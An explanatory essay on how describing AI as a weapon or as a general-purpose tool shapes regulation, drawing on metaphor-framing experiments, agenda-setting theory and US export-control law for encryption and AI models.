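# How Framing AI as a Weapon or as a General Tool Shapes Policy Choices

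## What does it mean to call a technology a weapon or a tool?

People who argue over how to regulate a new technology often start by saying what kind of thing it is. Some describe it mainly as a means of attack that must stay out of the wrong hands. Others describe it as something with many ordinary uses, which should spread while the law punishes people who do harm with it. Artificial intelligence (AI) received both descriptions within three weeks in the summer of 2026. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that a "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model past its built-in safeguards) of Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts that phrase with Anthropic's much milder account. On 1 July, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S.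 AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) called AI "a foundational innovation like electricity".

Few people would sell a cyber weapon to anyone with a credit card or require a passport to buy electricity. The rules for who can use AI therefore seem to depend a good deal on whether it is a weapon or a general tool, or at least on which of the two officials have in mind when they write them.

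### Frames

Academics call this kind of description a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a particular reading of it. That reading can define the problem, identify its cause, judge the people involved and recommend a remedy. His example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which might present a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not include all four parts, and Entman thinks that what a writer leaves out can matter as much as what goes in.

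A weapon frame, then, is a description of a technology mainly as a means of attack that governments must keep from the wrong hands. A tool frame is a description of it mainly as something with many ordinary uses, where law should target harmful uses. Entman's four parts come out like this:

| Part | Weapon frame | Tool frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An enemy or criminal may get a dangerous capability | Too few people benefit, or some people use the technology to do harm |
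| Cause | Release, theft or export of the item; weak safeguards around it | Barriers to access; the choices of particular users |
| Judgement | Whoever lets it spread is reckless | Whoever misuses it is to blame, and withholding it has victims too |
| Remedy | Licences, secrecy, limits on who may have it | Wide supply, safety standards, penalties for harmful acts |

Real arguments fit the table loosely. Sacks supplied the judgement when he wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". But Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also wrote that the administration values Anthropic's technology and sees the issue as easily resolved. People don't describe weapons like nerve gas in those terms. Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models open to the world and well regulated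 at home, but they grant that such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages if its guardrails failed. A writer's frame depends on which features the writer emphasizes, so mentioning a danger isn't enough to put someone in the weapon frame.

Comparing AI to electricity can also support different conclusions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the comparison more than once, and Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, pointed out that electricity comes with "a plethora of regulations and safety protocols". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, use electricity and the internet to show that a technology can transform a society and still be "normal", meaning nothing like a separate species with plans of its own. *Bullet Trains without Tracks*, a blog essay from June 2026, compares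 most nations' dependence on their information infrastructure, including AI models, to their dependence on the power grid, and says the American government accordingly treated Fable 5 as a strategic asset to be guarded.

"Weapon" is a similarly broad term. The Spectator Australia's headline *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) uses the most extreme weapon there is as its comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against that comparison on the grounds that a state either has the bomb or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its standing, while neither is true of electricity, machine guns or aircraft carriers. Since machine guns and aircraft carriers are also weapons, even someone who is sure that AI is a weapon still has to say which weapon it resembles.

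### Dual-use and general-purpose

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses or, more loosely, both harmless and harmful ones. A triggered spark gap, for instance, is a fast high-voltage switch. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves, and weapon designers can use it to set off a nuclear warhead. A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing.

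The spark gap is dual-use but not general-purpose. General-purpose technologies, however, are almost always dual-use, because armies find uses for anything so widely useful. AI is both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and it uses both terms to describe the debate. Scholars compare AI to nuclear technology partly because AI is dual-use. Critics reject the comparison because AI is general-purpose, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology. Both sides describe AI correctly, but they disagree about how much weight each fact should carry in writing rules.

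Sometimes a single capability can serve as both a weapon and a tool. Attackers look for flaws in a program so they can break into it, and the team that maintains the program looks for flaws so it can fix them. According to Scientific American, Mozilla said its Firefox team had used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that were later fixed. If a regulator required developers to remove this capability from the model, Mozilla would lose it along with the attackers. The regulator could instead try to limit access to legitimate users, or leave the model alone and prosecute break-ins.

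### Export control

Export control, an old branch of law, can be used to sort users by nationality. It requires companies and people to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The United States has two main control lists, each with its own licensing criteria. The State Department runs the munitions list, which covers arms, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department runs the dual-use list, which covers civilian goods with military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the Commerce rules, as Rozenshtein explains, anyone who gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

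### Words, legal categories and properties

People easily confuse the words used for a technology, the legal category officials put it in, and what it can do. The arguments over Fable 5 show how much these can differ.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) says the government classified the model as "a dangerous munition". In *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only*, Ronacher (2026) complained that the United States was treating such models "like weapons". Both writers were critics of the policy, so weapon vocabulary was not limited to its defenders. The vocabulary may fairly describe official attitudes, but "munition" is legally wrong. The order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June came from the Commerce Department, and Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use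 goods. A different department administers the munitions list.

Even the Commerce category is an awkward fit. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it, so sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. But Fable is a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the weights stay with the provider. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and gets an answer.

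The two sides also disagreed about the model's properties. Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic said a tester had used it to find a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, keeping foreigners away from this one model kept very little from them, whatever anyone called it. The danger Sacks saw, if he was right, would have been the same had he called Fable a consumer product. Only tests of the model and its competitors could settle the disagreement.

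The words and categories applied to a technology can also change while the technology stays the same. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption software from the munitions list to the dual-use list without any change to the code. In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which did not alter any model. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reported the speech and argued that such terms still do damage because they distort how people understand these systems and misdirect public concern. This causal claim may well be true, but it needs evidence from what people decide when the wording changes, and an opinion essay can't supply much of that.

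Officials may also pick a legal category for reasons that have little to do with how they see the technology. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes the use of export controls on AI companies to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, and calls the results "ad hoc legal contortions". Speed may have mattered as well. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by letter, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. An official who saw Fable as a faulty product and wanted it off the market by the evening might have sent the same letter. Only days earlier, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), a presidential order had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new AI models, so the government's actions that month give conflicting evidence of its frame.

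### Four older cases

AI is not the first technology to cause this argument, and four earlier disputes have had longer to play out.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For years the United States kept strong encryption software on its munitions list, although banks needed it as much as armies did.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Security testers use exploits to find flaws before criminals do, and spies and criminals buy them to break into computers.

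Locksmiths, hobbyists and burglars can all learn lock-picking from the same guides. American law mostly allows people to learn the skill and punishes those who carry picks intending to break in. This is a use-based rule, which punishes a harmful act or intent rather than restricting the item or knowledge.

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for 3D printing a working plastic pistol. The State Department told the group to take them down, saying that putting them online might be an unlicensed export of arms data.

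In all these cases, the disputed technology is, or can be put into, knowledge or software. It can be copied at almost no cost, the copies can't be recalled, and both attackers and defenders can use it. These features apply better to some cases than to others. An exploit helps defenders directly by showing them which hole to close. A pistol file helps a defender only in the sense that its owner may want a gun for protection, and it doesn't make anyone safer from other people's printed guns. Chemical weapons differ more because, although a recipe for nerve gas can be copied, making the gas takes ingredients, equipment and a site, all of which inspectors can look for. Chemicals are therefore a useful contrast, a dual-use field where weapon-style controls had physical things to target.

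Differences like these don't make the comparison useless. Hatz defends studying nuclear history for AI policy because much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity. When a policy that worked in one field would fail in another because the two differ, we learn something by finding that out. The same goes for locks and encryption, provided one keeps track of which differences matter.

### Lasting and working

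A rule is durable if it keeps its substance through court challenges, changes of government and technical change. It is effective if it reduces the misuse it targets, compared with having no rule, while keeping the burden on lawful use tolerable. A rule can easily be durable without being effective, or effective without being durable.

Suppose a country bans the export of a program that opens locked phones. The courts uphold the ban, four governments in a row keep it, and its wording covers each new generation of phones. But a firm across the border sells an equally good program. Export lawyers call this foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get an equivalent item from another country. Thieves abroad open as many phones as they would have without the ban, and the country's own software firms lose their customers among honest repair shops abroad. The ban is durable but not effective.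 If the two countries had instead jointly ordered every such program off sale immediately, and phone thefts had fallen by a third as a result before a judge struck the order down six weeks later, the order would have been effective but short-lived.

Durability is easier to observe than effectiveness. But a statute can stay on the books while officials add exceptions until hardly anything is left of it, which is why the definition refers to substance. Judging effectiveness requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. Phone thefts, for example, might have fallen that month because the police arrested a gang, not because of the rule.

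What counts as a "tolerable cost" depends on the frame. People who see a technology as a weapon will accept a rule that denies it to many lawful users, while those who see a tool will count each of those users as a loss. No definition settles this disagreement, but it is easier to discuss if people first estimate, separately, how much misuse the rule prevented and what lawful users gave up.

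## Do frames change what people and governments choose?

If people accept stricter rules for a technology they see as a weapon than for one they see as a tool, then whoever describes a new technology has some power over its regulation. Psychologists have measured how ordinary people respond to the same facts described in different ways, though mostly on subjects other than AI. Governments are harder to study, because researchers can't repeat years of policymaking with only the description changed.

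### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a short paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and coders sorted their suggestions into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties) and reform (looking for root causes, improving schools, reducing poverty). Of the students who read the beast version, 74% mostly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly all the students named something other than the metaphor, usually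 the statistics.

The pair then repeated the experiment with 253 American adults online, changing only one word between the two versions. The gap barely shrank, at 71% against 54%. It disappeared when they asked people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" first and then showed them a paragraph with no metaphor in it, so having the word in mind wasn't enough. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. They attribute this to people using an early metaphor to interpret the facts that follow. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they reported an effect even among people who couldn't remember the metaphor.

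If all of this effect carried over to AI, changing one word in a headline could move about one reader in six towards tighter controls. But other researchers had trouble replicating the original finding.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the original design left room for other explanations. It had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor raised support for enforcement or the virus metaphor lowered it. The rest of the paragraph contained phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that could reinforce either metaphor. They added a version that called crime just a "problem", and another set of texts without the supporting phrases. They ran the experiment four times, once in the Netherlands with 253 people and three times in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. They made the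 last sample larger because the first three could easily have missed a small effect.

The frame made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, but reading about crime at all did shift people toward enforcement. In the first two, Steen and colleagues asked for people's preferences before and after reading, and scored them from 0 (a person's top two measures were both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The Dutch average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the American one from 0.75 to 1.15. Similarly, a news story about an AI jailbreak could easily raise support for restrictions whether or not anyone quoted in it says "weapon".

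The dispute then centred on how to classify neighbourhood watches. Steen and colleagues had asked people to rank the same five measures as in the 2013 study. They had counted the measure covering neighbourhood watches and community outreach as enforcement, because people had rated it that way in 2011. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, collected new ratings in 2014 and found that people now thought of this measure as closer to reform. They reclassified it as reform and reanalysed the largest of the four experiments. Beast readers now chose enforcement about five percentage points more often than virus readers, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky found almost the same gap in a new experiment. When the measure was counted as enforcement, the pooled data from the two experiments showed virus readers wanting more enforcement than beast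 readers.

A result isn't very solid if it reverses when one answer is counted in a different category. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between just two measures, more street patrols and better schooling. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of people who read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus. They were also the choice of 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats. Party therefore made almost three times as much difference as the metaphor in this 2015 test, although the pair had written in 2011 that a single metaphor could make more difference than party.

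*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) is weak evidence for the effect. With 115 participants, the researchers found the expected difference only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, and only with a test for a difference in one direction. When they counted the mixed answers as the original experiment had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

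Most likely, one word shifts some people's answers by perhaps five to eight percentage points, and the original estimate of about eighteen was much too high. The effect could still be zero.

### Other political topics

Crime is only one subject, and a single pair of metaphors might be unusually weak or strong. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants in all. Each experiment compared a metaphorical message with a plain one. The overall effect was a Cohen's d of 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the metaphorical message was at about the 54th percentile of those who read the plain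 one. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002), found a similarly small effect on attitudes.

This figure could be too low or too high. Brugman and colleagues had to leave out the 2011 beast-and-virus study because it had no plain version, but they included all four experiments by Steen's team (Burgers belonged to both groups). Journal articles reported larger effects (0.13) than dissertations, conference papers and book chapters did (0.05). That gap could be chance, but we would also expect it if journals prefer positive results.

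The more useful finding is that metaphorical concepts had a larger effect than metaphorical words. Some experimenters added metaphorical words to a text, such as "battle" and "attack" in a description of politics. Others built the whole text on the logic of a comparison without necessarily using its vocabulary, as when an election report covers only each side's strategy for winning. The first kind of framing had an effect size (d) of 0.04, which is close to zero, and the second had a d of 0.22. Neither had a clear effect on what people said they intended to do.

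By this measure, calling a model a "cyber weapon" in passing should change very few minds. An article that never uses the term but discusses only which enemies could get the model and how to stop them should change more. This also fits Entman's idea that framing works by selecting some aspects of an issue and leaving out others.

Frames in general seem to have somewhat larger effects than metaphors alone. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, analysed 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small when people met competing frames, as those who followed the argument over Fable 5 did.

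### Metaphors for AI

Views of AI could be more or less sensitive to framing than views of crime. Steen and colleagues suggested that a metaphor might matter only when readers need it to make sense of the subject, and most people feel they already understand crime. Far fewer have a settled picture of what a language model is, so calling one a "weapon" might shape their views more. But Brugman and colleagues found that frames built on concepts had only about half as much effect on science and education topics as on others. The crime experiments didn't involve a technology or compare "weapon" with "tool", so they are indirect evidence about those two words.

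In a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, based on a survey of 2,000 adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that people on average weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. So someone who comes to see AI as a weapon might want more of it for their own army, a treaty limiting every army's, or both. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions may well have changed, but people can still want both.

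In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) let people supply their own metaphors for AI instead of assigning them, as an experiment would. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and kept 11,790 usable answers. They grouped most of these into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief, and scored each answer for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. Together, the scores and the metaphors accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. People who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less.

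That is a strong relationship for survey data, but it doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. An illustrator who thinks AI companies copied her drawings will call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. Cheng and colleagues cite the beast-and-virus result as established when they explain why metaphors matter, but the people in their study chose their own metaphors. The study also measured trust and adoption, which are different from policy preferences. A person can trust a tool and still want the law to keep it from terrorists.

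To test the effect on policy choices directly, researchers could give all participants the same facts about a model's abilities and randomly assign whether they see it described as a weapon, a tool or neither. They would then ask about particular rules, such as export licences or longer sentences for AI-assisted break-ins. Some participants would need to read both descriptions, as newspaper readers do.

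### How an issue changes hands

Most export rules never come before voters, so frames may not influence them mainly through public opinion. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described another route in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their terms, an issue's policy image is the common understanding of it, including both facts and feelings. Its venue is the body with authority to decide on it, such as an agency, a congressional committee or a court.

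In their account, a small circle of officials and interested firms can run an issue for decades under a favourable image that few outsiders question. Opponents who keep losing in that venue have an incentive to promote a different image that makes the issue look like another body's responsibility. If another body takes up the issue, its staff bring their own expertise, duties and allies, and make different policy. Their decisions attract attention, which strengthens the new image, and the stronger image attracts more venues. Policy can therefore stand still for a long time and then change quickly.

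Civilian nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s Americans mostly heard about cheap electricity and scientific progress, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, dealt with a single friendly joint committee of Congress. From the late 1960s critics talked about accidents and pollution instead. They challenged licences in court and found allies in other committees and in state governments. Safety rules tightened, and in 1974 Congress voted to break up the commission. Reactors were also getting bigger and more expensive in those years, so the industry's image wasn't the only thing that changed.

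The theory doesn't require frames to persuade many people. A description that shifts survey responses by only five percentage points could still have a large effect on policy if it also moves a technology from an agency that promotes exports to one that handles counterintelligence. Control of commercial encryption exports made a similar move between agencies in 1996, from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

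A frame can also change officials' minds within a single venue. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, give the example of the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of scientists and social scientists argued that a missile shield was dangerous because the other side would build more missiles to get past it. This was a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, and they persuaded important American officials who had seen a shield as simply protective. Everyone involved still thought of missiles as weapons. But the scientists also agreed closely on concrete policy goals and had good contacts in Washington and among their Soviet counterparts, so it is hard to say how much the new understanding would have achieved on its own.

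### Analogies in AI policy

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that each analogy inherited for AI has brought its own kind of rule, and that the result is an incoherent patchwork. Regulators who treat AI as a product ask for safety assessments before sale. Those who think of it as an online platform extend rules on content and personal data to it. Comparisons with nuclear plants and aviation lead to testing and incident reports, and seeing AI as a source of economic growth leads to subsidies for chips.

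Their account is plausible, and analogies surely help lawyers decide which existing statute to copy. But it is weaker as evidence that analogies drive policy, because they are interpreting rules that were already written. They find that the European Union's AI Act treats AI as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary, and that the United States and China use similar mixtures. If every government uses most of the analogies, the analogies can't explain much of the difference between governments' policies.

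Hatz sorted the works in her review by how they use the nuclear comparison. They apply it to four problems: how to govern a technology in its early years, how to handle rivalry between states, what international bodies to create, and how to make AI safe domestically. Some propose a direct copy, such as an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others use the language of deterrence to describe competition over AI, or cite the sweeping plans for international control that governments discussed in the 1940s to show that bold ideas deserve consideration.

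Comparing AI to nuclear weapons doesn't settle which policies people recommend, either. Some who make the comparison can end up opposing standard weapon controls such as secrecy, which was common in nuclear history. Toby Ord takes Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning against relying on secrecy for AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs. Many of the reviewed authors who discuss an atomic-style agency for AI also stress that software is much harder to inspect than uranium.

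Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. This suits her purpose, but it leaves no comparison group. Authors who compare AI to electricity or aviation might make similar recommendations or very different ones. Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of AI analogies, which Hatz cites, includes fire, climate change, the human brain and first contact with aliens. With so many options, someone who already wants a policy can usually find an analogy that supports it.

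### Which comes first, the frame or the policy?

That raises the possibility that officials choose a description to justify what they have already decided to do. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention Ronald Reagan's "war on drugs" as a case where a change of metaphor came with a change of policy, including longer mandatory sentences. But the case fits the reverse explanation just as well, because a president who already wanted longer sentences would have had good reason to talk about war.

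Agencies have their own reason to favor a particular label, since it can bring a new thing within their powers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that in the United States, Bitcoin is property for tax purposes and a commodity for the commodity trading regulator. Each label captures something true about Bitcoin, but each is also the one that the agency using it needs. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the venue shapes the image here at least as much as the reverse.

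A third possibility is that a technology's danger explains both how officials frame it and how they regulate it. Officials call nerve gas a weapon and control it strictly because it kills people. Comparing nerve gas with spreadsheets would show a perfect match between frame and policy even if the frame had no effect on the policy.

Government records can help separate these explanations. If an agency's memos show staff drafting an export ban in March, but the word "weapon" first appears in the press release in June, the frame was probably a justification. If staff opposed a ban until a briefing compared the product to a missile, and then changed their position while the test results, budget and political leadership stayed the same, the comparison probably mattered.

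What an agency does after a frame fails also helps show how much the frame influenced its choice. If a court rejects the national-security argument for a rule and the agency issues the same rule a month later in the name of consumer protection, the rule didn't depend on the first argument. The frame mattered more if the agency drops the rule or hands the matter to a body with milder powers. When an agency gives up authority because it has come to see a technology differently, that is especially good evidence that frames affect choices, because the agency is acting against its own interest.

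Comparing countries or periods that treated the same technology differently keeps its basic properties roughly fixed, which addresses most of the third explanation. Experiments on officials would also help. Most participants in the crime experiments were students or online volunteers paid about a dollar to read a paragraph. An official who has worked on export licences for ten years knows more, has more at stake and may be much harder to sway with a single word.

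The first two explanations can both be true of the same rule at different times. Stix and Maas warn that framings of AI may harden as public perceptions and interests settle around them. An official might call a model a weapon only because the export statute is the quickest law to use. The agency then hires licensing staff, companies build compliance departments, and the next official takes over a technology that the government has always handled as a weapon. Checking for this requires studying a rule after the officials who wrote it have left, which is easier with older technologies than with AI.

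## What changes in law when something is classed as a weapon?

When officials class a product as a weapon, anyone selling it abroad normally needs the government's approval for each buyer, and officials can refuse without showing that the refusal will do any good. Companies can usually sell ordinary software abroad without asking for permission.

Suppose eight people in Ohio write a program that encrypts office files. They have no staff abroad, so they sell through a distributor in Brazil. The distributor supplies small shops, which sell to dentists, accountants and anyone else. A criminal or a hostile army might buy a copy. American lawmakers could respond by requiring an arms licence or a dual-use licence, punishing people who use the program to do harm, or placing duties on the firm.

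| | Arms licence | Dual-use licence | Crime of use or intent | Duty on the maker or provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | State Department, consulting Defense and others | Commerce Department, consulting State, Defense and Energy | Prosecutor, then judge and jury | Legislature or regulator |
| Who must show what? | Seller identifies a specific buyer, use and destination | Seller shows that the product and destination qualify | Prosecutor proves the act, and usually the intent | Provider shows that it meets the standard |
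| Must the seller name the buyer? | Yes, and everyone who handles the goods | Often not | No | Only if the duty is to check customers |
| Does foreign availability count? | Not among the factors in the statute | Yes, with large exceptions | No | Not formally |
| Can courts review the decision? | Not the listing, and licences hardly at all | Hardly at all | Yes, by trial and appeal | Usually |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | Seller and lawful customers | Seller and lawful customers, usually for less time | Victims, because police mostly act after the harm | Provider, which must comply before it sells |

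### Finding out which list applies

The firm first has to know which export list its program is on. If it is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a ruling on whether the munitions list covers the item. Companies can also use the procedure to ask the department to remove an item from that list, according to *Commodity jurisdiction* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

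The firm submits a form with the program's specifications, brochures and design history. Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the State Department must give a preliminary response within ten working days. If 45 days pass without a final ruling, the firm may ask officials to speed up the decision. If it loses, it may appeal twice, each time to more senior officials in the same department. Officials look at what the product is and what it can do. Under a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, they can't decide on intended civilian use alone, so the firm can't win just by showing that the program is meant for dentists.

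Even a favourable ruling only tells the firm which department to deal with. *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the ruling is not permission to export. The bureau is the Commerce Department agency that runs the dual-use list.

This procedure gives the department with the stricter rules the main say over whether to give up control of an item. The State Department consults Defense and Commerce, but that doesn't always help the exporter. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as a strong adviser on encryption exports. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it has an obvious reason to oppose selling strong encryption abroad. Congress also made removing an item from the munitions list slower than adding one. Under the Arms Export Control Act,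 the president must notify Congress 30 days before removing anything, and the same section sets no waiting period for additions.

### An arms licence

Most commercial encryption is on the dual-use list today. If the State Department instead classed the Ohio program as a munition, the firm would have to register with the department and pay a fee, even if it gave up exporting to Brazil, because the rule covers manufacturers who never export.

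The exporter then applies for a licence. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* requires a purchase order, contract or similar document, and the exporter must determine the specific end user, end use and destination before applying. The application must also list every freight forwarder and consignee. The Ohio firm can't complete this step because its end users are future customers of a shop in Recife, whom it can't yet identify.

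It could instead ask to stock the distributor's warehouse, but officials normally allow this only if they have already approved a distribution agreement. The distributor would then need written approval to sell to anyone the licence didn't cover.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, identify two features that made arms licences such an obstacle to commercial encryption. The first is this requirement to name the customer, because resellers often don't know who the final buyers are or won't tell their suppliers. The second is that approval took weeks or months, often longer than businesses allow for buying even a major system. Both writers worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to lose foreign customers, but the current rules support their description of the paperwork.

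Even after licensing a sale, the State Department can revoke the licence without prior notice whenever it thinks this would serve world peace, national security or foreign policy, "or is otherwise advisable". The firm gets as much of an explanation as security allows and has 30 days to ask for reconsideration.

Courts offer little help to a firm that disputes a classification. Congress has barred judges since 1989 from reviewing whether an item belongs on the munitions list, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*. The department's regulations also place licensing decisions outside the ordinary law under which courts review agencies. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and in the 1990s federal courts heard a free-speech challenge to the encryption controls. A wilful violation of the rules can bring 20 years in prison.

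The sharpest contrast with dual-use control is in the treatment of foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The Arms Export Control Act lists what officials must consider before issuing a licence: whether the export would feed an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, make conflict more likely or damage arms-control agreements. The list does not include foreign availability. As Diffie and Landau point out, officials who think an export militarily unwise can block it even if the buyer is likely to get the product anyway. If a German company sells an equally good program in Recife, the State Department can still refuse the Ohio firm a licence, and the dentist will buy the German program.

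### A dual-use licence

The Commerce Department mostly controls goods by product category and destination, without examining every customer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in the U.S. Code (2021), commits the government to fully considering how these controls would affect the American economy before using them. License applicants pay no fee, and Congress expressed the view that officials should generally decide within 30 days.

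The encryption rules that Commerce issued in January 2000, and has since simplified, would have suited the Ohio firm much better. The firm could have submitted the program for a single review and shipped it after 30 days if it heard nothing, although officials could demand more time. A product qualified as "retail" if it was widely sold or freely available and needed neither customisation for each user nor extensive support after the sale. With that status, the distributor could have supplied shops all over Brazil without anyone recording the dentists' names. Tailoring the program for individual clients would have ended its retail status. The firm might still have sold it to a Brazilian company, but would probably have needed a licence to sell it to a Brazilian ministry.

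Commerce can also end a sale abruptly. Under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, it may suspend or revoke any licence or licence exemption. It may also impose a new licence requirement on a single company by individual notice, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The 2018 Act exempts most of this work from the usual judicial review and sets the same 20-year maximum sentence. A firm whose product is not on the munitions list therefore gets a faster process and fewer questions about its customers, but very little protection if officials decide to stop a sale.

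### Foreign availability as a test

Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing officials consider whether a product was available abroad, according to the National Research Council's history. The 2018 Act acknowledges that controls on widely available goods are generally less effective when only one country imposes them, and it requires Commerce to have a process for checking whether a foreign equivalent makes a control pointless.

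Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* gives the details. An exporter must address four points:

- the buyer's country can actually get the item;
- the item comes from a source outside the United States;
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective;
- its quality is comparable.

A company that is refused a licence has 90 days to file a claim, with evidence such as foreign catalogues, production figures or eyewitness statements. Once Commerce accepts the claim for assessment, it has four months to decide. If the company wins, Commerce approves the licence or lifts the control, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding on national-security grounds. A president who overrides the finding must negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to cut off the supply. This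 condition is sensible because the control can only work if the negotiations succeed.

The procedure doesn't help the Ohio firm because it excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list to the dual-use list in 1996. According to the presidential order behind this exclusion, reproduced in the U.S. Code, officials couldn't discuss the foreign availability of such products in public or in court without exposing classified information. The commerce secretary may consider foreign availability but doesn't have to. So when encryption officially became a dual-use good, its sellers did not get the right that most distinguishes dual-use goods from arms.

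The procedure may not help other exporters much either. It applies only to controls imposed for national security, and it still rests on a 1979 statute that Congress largely repealed in 2018. Its list of "controlled countries", which dates from 1996, includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Bulgaria, all now members of NATO. People probably don't use the procedure often, since no one has corrected the list.

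### Why strength doesn't work like calibre

Officials first used strength to decide which encryption to class as a weapon. Diffie and Landau compare this to sorting guns by calibre. Civilians use small arms for hunting, sport and protection, but only armies use artillery. A size limit separates the two fairly well because hardly any civilian wants a howitzer, which is expensive, heavy and unsuitable for hunting.

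Strong encryption has none of these drawbacks. Its strength depends largely on the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the work of someone trying every possible key. A 56-bit key is 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000, times harder to break than a 40-bit key, but the program takes about the same resources to build and run. Civilians also need strong encryption. A bank that moves a billion dollars needs encryption as good as a general's, and both may use the same software.

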